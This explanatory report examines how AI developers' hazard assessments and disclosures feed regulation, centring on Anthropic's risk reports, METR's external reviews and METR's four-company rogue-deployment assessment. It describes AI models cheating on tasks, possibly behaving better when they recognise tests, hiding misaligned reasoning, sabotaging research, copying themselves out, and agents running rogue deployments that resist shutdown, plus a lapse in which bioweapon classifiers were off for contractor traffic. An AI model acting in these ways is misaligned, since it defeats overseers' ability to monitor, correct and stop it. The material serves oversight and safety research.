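# AI developers' own hazard assessments and their public disclosure as inputs to regulation

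## What developers examine, what they publish and who checks it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff test new models for hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software. Risk is how likely the resulting harm is and how bad it would be. Staff do much of this testing through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A developer carries out a self-assessment when its own staff examine the hazards of its models and practices.

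A legislature has limited time and must choose which AI issues to address, such as cyberattacks, job losses, the theft of models or what companies do with models they never sell. Developers' assessments could help it choose, if enough of each finding reaches the people who write the law.

### From a test to a regulatory goal

A developer's hazard assessment informs regulation in five steps: a test shows a hazard, staff record it, the company publishes some of it, outsiders dispute it, and a government sets or changes a regulatory goal. In an invented example, a developer has trained a model but not announced it. Staff place the model in a copy of an office network with forty computers, give it five hours and instruct it to reach the payroll server. It succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts, while the previous model never succeeded.

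A test can miss a hazard because staff look only for the hazards they can think of. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that in early 2023 linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that models that only produced text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. A test's settings can also hide a hazard. The count in the payroll test might have been zero with one hour instead of five.

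Whoever writes up a result can turn "7 of 20" into the vaguer "limited success under favourable conditions". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so that it ships on time. It also describes groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. An employee who disagrees with the official record may have nowhere to raise an objection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them. They added that whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many AI risks broke no law.

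Developers leave out more detail when they publish. They release safety frameworks (their rules for identifying severe risks and for what they will do about them) and system cards, which accompany a model and report its test results and safeguards. Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover all its relevant models, including some it has not released. The system card in the example might state that the model "improved at network intrusion" and remains below the framework's threshold, but omit the 7, the 20 and the five hours. Developers have good grounds for some redaction, the removal of text for reasons such as safety, law or trade secrecy, since a full account of the attack would show others how to carry it out. But outside readers cannot tell whether a missing detail would have helped a criminal or embarrassed the company.

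Outsiders then dispute the finding. One security specialist objects that 7 in 20 is too high because nobody was defending the copied network, while another objects that it is too low because real intruders take weeks. Both need the logs and the set-up to make their case, but published accounts tend to lack them. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out methods, and that companies and outside testers seldom publish a substantive threat model (an account of who might attack whom and how). Without those details, the argument easily turns into one about the company's motives.

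A government may still act on what is left. Legislators who had been drafting rules for chatbots might decide that hospitals and utilities need time to repair their systems before such a model goes on sale. They might also misread the result or learn of it too late. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which left out general-purpose "foundation" models, as a case of regulators caught off guard.

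### Why developers know first

Developers can examine a model before the public can use it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Developers also have versions that customers never get, such as "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful, and so let testers measure ability without refusals interfering. Some tests also require a developer's computers and engineers. To estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with its downloadable model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful uses. It asked outsiders to review the method but not to repeat the work, because few groups beyond the major companies could have done so, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Once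 a model is on sale, its developer can often see how people use it. Kolt and colleagues list usage trends and statistics among the information that governments would need from developers.

The gap is widest in internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public could not have tested Model 2 or known to ask about it. More such models may follow. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research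 to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but these researchers are close to the work.

An AI model can cause harm without being released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), an essay by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, lists theft of the model, misuse by the company's own employees, and AI agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. In other high-risk fields, regulators start examining a product before it leaves the company, when its risks are least understood. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where governments generally lack even basic information about how companies use their models internally.

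Developers know their models but may know much less about the hospital network or laboratory where the harm would occur. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes that they may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified tests.

### Why they may shade what they report

Developers have financial reasons both to play down hazards and to disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public, which means persuading investors that the business is growing fast while assuring governments that its models pose no unacceptable risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A bad test result can delay a product. Some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*,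 which relays Axios reporting. But a share sale also encourages disclosure, because investors can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*.

Developers also have competitive and legal reasons not to publish. A description of a new capability may teach competitors something, and a company that reports its failures when others don't will be the only one embarrassed. A written finding that a model can break into networks would also help anyone who sues after a break-in. Kolt and colleagues list all these worries and add that a legal duty to disclose results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. BSA, a software industry group, gave the same warning to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency,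 and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that outside pressure may work against rigorous self-examination. BSA's members would bear the burden of disclosure rules, so its word alone is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a company has no results to disclose from a test it didn't run.

Developers can also have reason to overstate a hazard when their warnings could influence the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both companies sell access to closed models and stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The companies' warnings may still be right, but a reader who allows only for understatement will sometimes adjust in the wrong direction.

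As early as 2019, researchers accused OpenAI of overstating the danger of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a post of 14 February, warned that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, its training code and its data. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative, with critics saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Nvidia's Anima Anandkumar objected, in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, that secrecy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from building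 their own models. The EFF, a digital rights group, rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" because security researchers who use it intend to publish eventually, and OpenAI had set no date. OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied the effects. A Cornell team found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72, and a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that the company could not know of every threat. The lack of strong evidence is equally consistent with the fear having been exaggerated and with the delay having helped. Several outsiders had by then rebuilt the model in whole or in part.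 One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding it mainly slowed work on detecting fake text. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a retrospective from a Georgetown University research centre, reported that people in AI policy largely approved of the experiment, but that researchers agreed on no firm publication norms that year.

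### Who checks

An outside body can check a self-assessment in two ways. In an external review, it publishes a judgment of the assessment based on the developer's report and some non-public material. In an external audit, it itself checks the developer's systems, practices or claims against a standard, with access to non-public information. A reviewer of the payroll test would read the staff's write-up, ask for the redacted pages and say whether 7 successes in 20 support the company's conclusion. An auditor would run the test again or design a harder one, and check whether the company did what its safety framework requires after such a result.

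The meaning of "audit" varies. Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and his colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work with deep and secure access, and in January 2026 they judged that auditing in this sense did not yet exist. Yet they count one published review of a company's risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Who pays outside testers and who controls what they publish matter as much as what the testers are called. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the results. But testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract calls the tester "Supplier" and treats the output of unreleased models as confidential. A tester working on these terms is a contractor, even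 if its staff are scrupulous and its findings unwelcome. An independent body chooses its own questions, publishes without the developer's permission and does not need the developer's money. A tester that declines OpenAI's payment meets only the last of these conditions.

Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most outside testers had the same access to models as ordinary users. Those with more access relied on companies' goodwill for it, and sometimes for funding. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States had tested some models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. In 2024, NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones but unlikely to be enough, since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

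### Publication and confidential reporting

A developer can also report a finding to a regulator in confidence, including details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish, such as how the model got through the payroll network. Laws in California and the European Union now require some self-assessment and reporting. In 2024, the question of who should receive which information was still largely open, and Kolt and colleagues proposed an early answer. They wrote it partly at Google DeepMind, so a developer was involved in the design.

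They wanted to give policymakers enough information about the technology to choose regulatory objectives. Only governments would receive information on development and deployment: training methods, computing power, upcoming training runs, and current and planned uses. Test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that also reported. In the example, rivals and security specialists would learn of the 7 successes in 20, but only officials would learn how the company had trained the model. The proposal acknowledges that the boundary between the two categories is blurry, because a technique that makes a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a commercial secret.

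Kolt and colleagues suggest addressing the fear of lawsuits with safe harbours, legal rules that would shield a company from liability arising from its reports. They also suggest penalties for false or incomplete reports, with approved independent auditors to help detect them. They acknowledge that the receiving agency would need tight security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and that governments would have to build this capacity.

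Developers can combine publication with confidential reporting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models through high-level public summaries, redacted reports or secure audits. The public part matters because only people given access by the government or the developer can dispute a confidential finding. If none of them notices that the payroll network had no defenders, regulators can write the figure of 7 in 20 into a rule before any other specialist has seen it.

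## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the dangers of its models, and it has let METR read fuller versions in confidence and publish a judgment of them. It issued a pilot report in October 2025, a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and broader periodic reports in February and August 2026. In each report, Anthropic rates the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, using terms such as "very low". A legislator who wants to rely on such a rating needs to know who decided it, on what evidence, and whether anyone outside the company could have objected.

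### How Anthropic makes a report

Anthropic first issued its voluntary safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it often. Under earlier versions, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The new version separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports. Because the framework now makes fewer fixed promises about safeguards, more depends on what the company reports. The August report came under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

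A report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. (A misaligned model acts on aims its makers did not intend.) At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research inside the company fully autonomously. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months. In between, it must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic itself judges what counts as "significantly", so an internal model that staff consider only slightly riskier can stay out of the public record.

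The reports deal with four threats:

- People with basic technical training use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A well-funded team uses a model to develop new weapons of this kind.
- A misaligned model with wide access inside an important organisation sabotages its work.
- AI automates research, above all research on AI itself, so fast that it upsets the balance of power or multiplies the other dangers.

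The list leaves out cyberattacks, an omission that the AI commentator Zvi (2026) called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and does not use the figures for deaths and damage in California's law. A "very low" rating therefore doesn't rule out a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars in damage.

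For each threat, Anthropic must describe its tests, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk, and list the goals it has missed and the safeguards it has changed since the last report. If it wants to go ahead mainly because competitors pose much the same danger, it must publish what it knows about those competitors.

Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and write the draft. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The draft and the internal criticism go to the chief executive, who is also responsible for Anthropic's revenue, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and deployment may continue. They then inform the board and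 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision.

Anthropic may redact the public version for safety, legal, privacy or trade-secrecy reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a short reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. Before July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it, but Anthropic decided that some material was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These rules give dissenting employees a way to object, which the signatories of the 2024 open letter said they lacked.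 About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. It must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic gave the Trust this power in April (Anthropic, 2026).

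A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has reached, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice its pace before AI contributed much to the research. In that case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, progress is ninefold a year. A doubled pace would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81.

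Anthropic revised this test in July. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but other obstacles slow it enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic argues that it wants to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect one. That is reasonable as a definition of runaway progress, but it also means AI could do most of the research at a developer without triggering a review.

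Redactions are significant if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that redactions are significant. But if Anthropic judges that a model falls just short of the research threshold, it can redact the report heavily without having to get an outside review, unless the Trust steps in.

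The rules on choosing reviewers are stricter. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and the ways they can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic should also avoid groups whose income and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. It consults its board about the choice and needs the Trust's approval.

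Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company may withhold information from them only if the law forbids sharing it or if it must do so to protect its legal rights. The reviewers assess the information, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. On paper, they have more freedom than the outside testers whose publications need OpenAI's approval.

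Anthropic chose to have METR's three reviews done, and the terms were looser than those in the policy. None of the reviews followed from a finding that a model was highly capable.

### METR's first two reviews

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. They asked whether the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or copying itself out of the company. They argued that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to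 have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique, questioned key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, though the answers are unpublished. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low and that the redactions were reasonable. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic dealt with many of the objections and METR added some new ones. The exchange improved the report before publication, but outside readers cannot see most of what METR first found wrong.

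The main remaining disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of bad intent. METR thought the model might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that is too simple to need writing down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it would lead to significant sabotage risk.

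By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its newest model could not automate the company's research. It had promised to write sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because showing that a model was below the threshold for doing so depended on assessments that were, in its words, "more subjective than we would like". In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic again put the risk at very low but not negligible.

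METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed with the rating but disputed more of the reasoning. One major objection concerned evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing this effect in depth. METR also pointed to misbehaviour such as cheating on tasks, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR doubted would reliably reveal a worrying new ability.

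METR was uncertain about one step in Anthropic's argument, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessors. It rejected another step, that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the earlier model's good record to apply to it. METR found this argument too weak, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately about changes in scale and training.

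METR also learned of faults through private correspondence with Anthropic that the public report did not mention. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for anything that might reward power-seeking, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Staff had then checked those by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at this than its published score suggested, which was reassuring about the model. But METR became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. An outside specialist could not have reached either conclusion from the published report alone.

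METR thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little downside. METR also said that its confidence in the overall rating rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a government would not have if it had to decide before release.

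### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, covered five pages of the broader February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the model as far from being able to fully automate research in AI or other key fields. By then, models scored so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer measured the models' ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

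The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to its tools and its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to those tools and guides it through a task. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. Even if every respondent had chosen that answer, the result would not have shown that the risk was very low.

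Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer from the others. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with the employees whose answers implied a low risk. It later explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The February report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

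One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a "no". The published sentence presented an initial split of eleven to five as sixteen to nothing. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states more accurately that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up.

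The correction affects one answer out of sixteen, and METR did not think it changed the conclusion. It was more concerned that the other fifteen answers could prove little. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would help decide whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might nudge people towards lower estimates. It classed the wording, the small sample and the selective follow-up as minor problems. It had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

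METR classed two of the survey's other weaknesses as significant: it lacked a range of answers below 50 per cent, and employees may be poor judges of the matter. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt that people can estimate such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical of guesses, made after little time with a model, about the most that model could achieve with better tools.

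Even a perfect survey would have left a gap, because it asked about replacing a researcher, and METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically before it replaced everyone. The dangers that Anthropic described could already arise if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in, say, weapons research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for this assumption.

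METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model doing so. Anthropic had also privately shared some information that made the risk look lower, though METR did not find this sufficient without the outside evidence. A regulator who had read only the report would have had the right rating without good grounds for it, and could not have known whether the same method would work on the next model.

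METR recommended offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage, and also surveying more people with neutrally worded questions. It also suggested tracking how efficient AI methods become and how much the company spends on research, since changes in either might give earlier warning.

The review had limits. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished two versions on 27 April. One version, which METR (2026) recommended to readers, judged the report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, so it moved the missing answer to an appendix and found no problem with how the company presented its evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It removed nothing, and a veto would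 have been hard to hide because METR was free to mention publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent disclosures that agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the decision.

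These labels are hard to use in a rule, because a law that required action at "medium" would leave the developer to decide what the word meant. Zvi doubted that anyone had strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", and leaned towards "medium" himself. In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the system card for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Seven weeks later, the company's official position was "low".

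The August report also contained the first public measurements of Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily. It scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, with a wide margin of error. The gap was larger on CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that came up in Anthropic's own work and that its staff have since solved. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, already diagnosed reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent, as Zvi reported. Anthropic had not put Model 2 through the full set of tests it runs before a public release. It had carried out a shorter review before using the model internally, and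 had started with a limited deployment in better-controlled parts of the business.

Anthropic held that no model had yet crossed the threshold for automated research. Claude models wrote a large majority of the code for its products and systems, which made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company conceded that its clearest tests could no longer measure improvement. Deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold therefore depended increasingly on judgment, as it had in February. The same threshold determines whether Anthropic must have a report reviewed.

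The most serious lapse in the report involved contractors. Anthropic pays outside workers to converse with its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. It also runs classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the contractors' platforms. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

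Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search what people had typed during those eleven months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged any serious misuse, since 133 million exchanges were too many for staff to read.

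After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic also discovered that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It reported that nobody had taken the models themselves or reached customer data.

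The discovery undermined the February report, in which Anthropic had rated the risk of people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" without considering the contractors' platforms. In August it raised the February rating to "low" and warned that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. METR's May review had not covered the weapons sections, and even a reviewer who read them closely would have found no mention of the platforms. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to trace the traffic through Anthropic's systems and determine which of it the classifiers were checking.

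### Candour, a rewritten threshold and no review

Anthropic did not have to tell the public about most of this. Nobody outside the company seems to have known that the classifiers were missing, and disclosing it did not help the company's reputation. Zvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind after reading this one. The disclosures left him somewhat more confident in the company, provided it was not leaving out the worst. The Next Web noted that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic said that it wanted other developers to look for the same gaps. Even governments that distrust the ratings can use the finding by asking every developer whether its safeguards cover contractors.

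Anthropic also published a critique by an AI model. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report left out or misrepresented what the company knew. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that called the draft candid overall but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, allowing some test material to leak into training. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without resolving them. Mythos 5 was not an independent reviewer, as its review acknowledged, because it was assessing claims about Claude models for the company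 that trained it. But it had wide access to internal records, and the public could learn from its objections that the report left out something important.

Anthropic's handling of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is harder to defend. Until 26 May 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Anthropic then revised the wording "to better track the threat model of concern", and a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the policy's example, the model would enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would need to be capable of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

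In February, before the change, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced attackers make new weapons. By August it accepted that its models might give such attackers significant help, but held that they did not meet the new threshold, so its official conclusion was still that no model had crossed the threshold.

There is a case for the new wording, because the old phrase, "significantly help", is vague and could cover a model that only saves an expert some research time. If a shortage of specialists is what prevents these weapons, the model to watch for is one that can replace a specialist. Zvi accepted this as the main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now overlook other ways a model could help. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it and seems harmless, and argued that the bar for doing so should be much higher,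 especially when a crossing is imminent. A threshold is fixed in advance to bind the company later, when it has a product to sell and reasons to find the rule too strict.

The change also affects when governments receive information. When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its biological safeguards to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations for early detection and response with policymakers. A stricter definition of crossing delays these steps. Officials who want the information sooner would have to ask for it, or require it by law at the level of "significant help".

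When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. The policy did not otherwise require one, because Anthropic had concluded that no model met the research threshold. A METR employee had tried to get around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. But this tested one safeguard, not the report's reasoning. Zvi thought the Trust should ask for a review next time at the latest. It is unclear whether anyone has reviewed the August report since. Under the policy, a reviewer could normally read the fully redacted incident and tell the public whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold it.

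## METR's assessment of four companies from the inside

In February 2026 METR began a pilot in which it wrote the risk assessment itself, whereas its reviews of Anthropic's reports had judged documents written by the company. It used internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May and ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies.

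METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. This was not strictly an audit, because the industry had no agreed standard on this that METR could check the companies against.

### How METR gathered its evidence

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (written reasoning). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR also ran its own tests and drew on public material such as system cards.

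METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, correcting details or adding information. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas Anthropic had held a veto over METR's May review.

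A company could therefore redact a fact that supported a conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. The report noted a redaction only if METR considered it highly relevant to the risk. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, though it admitted that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

### What METR found

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

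The agents were good at programming but had poor judgment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one example from 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Such an agent might be able to set up a rogue deployment but would struggle to keep it secret.

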